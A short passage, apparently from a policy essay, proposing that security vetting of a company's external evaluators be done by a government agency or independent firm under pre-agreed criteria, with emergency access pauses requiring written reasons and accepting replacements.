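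Vetting is harder to arrange, because a company that vets its own evaluators could reject those who criticise it on security grounds. A government agency or an independent firm could do the checks instead, using criteria that the company and the evaluator's employer agree on in advance. The company could still pause an evaluator's access immediately in an emergency, but it should have to give the independent reviewer written reasons and accept a replacement from the evaluator's employer.
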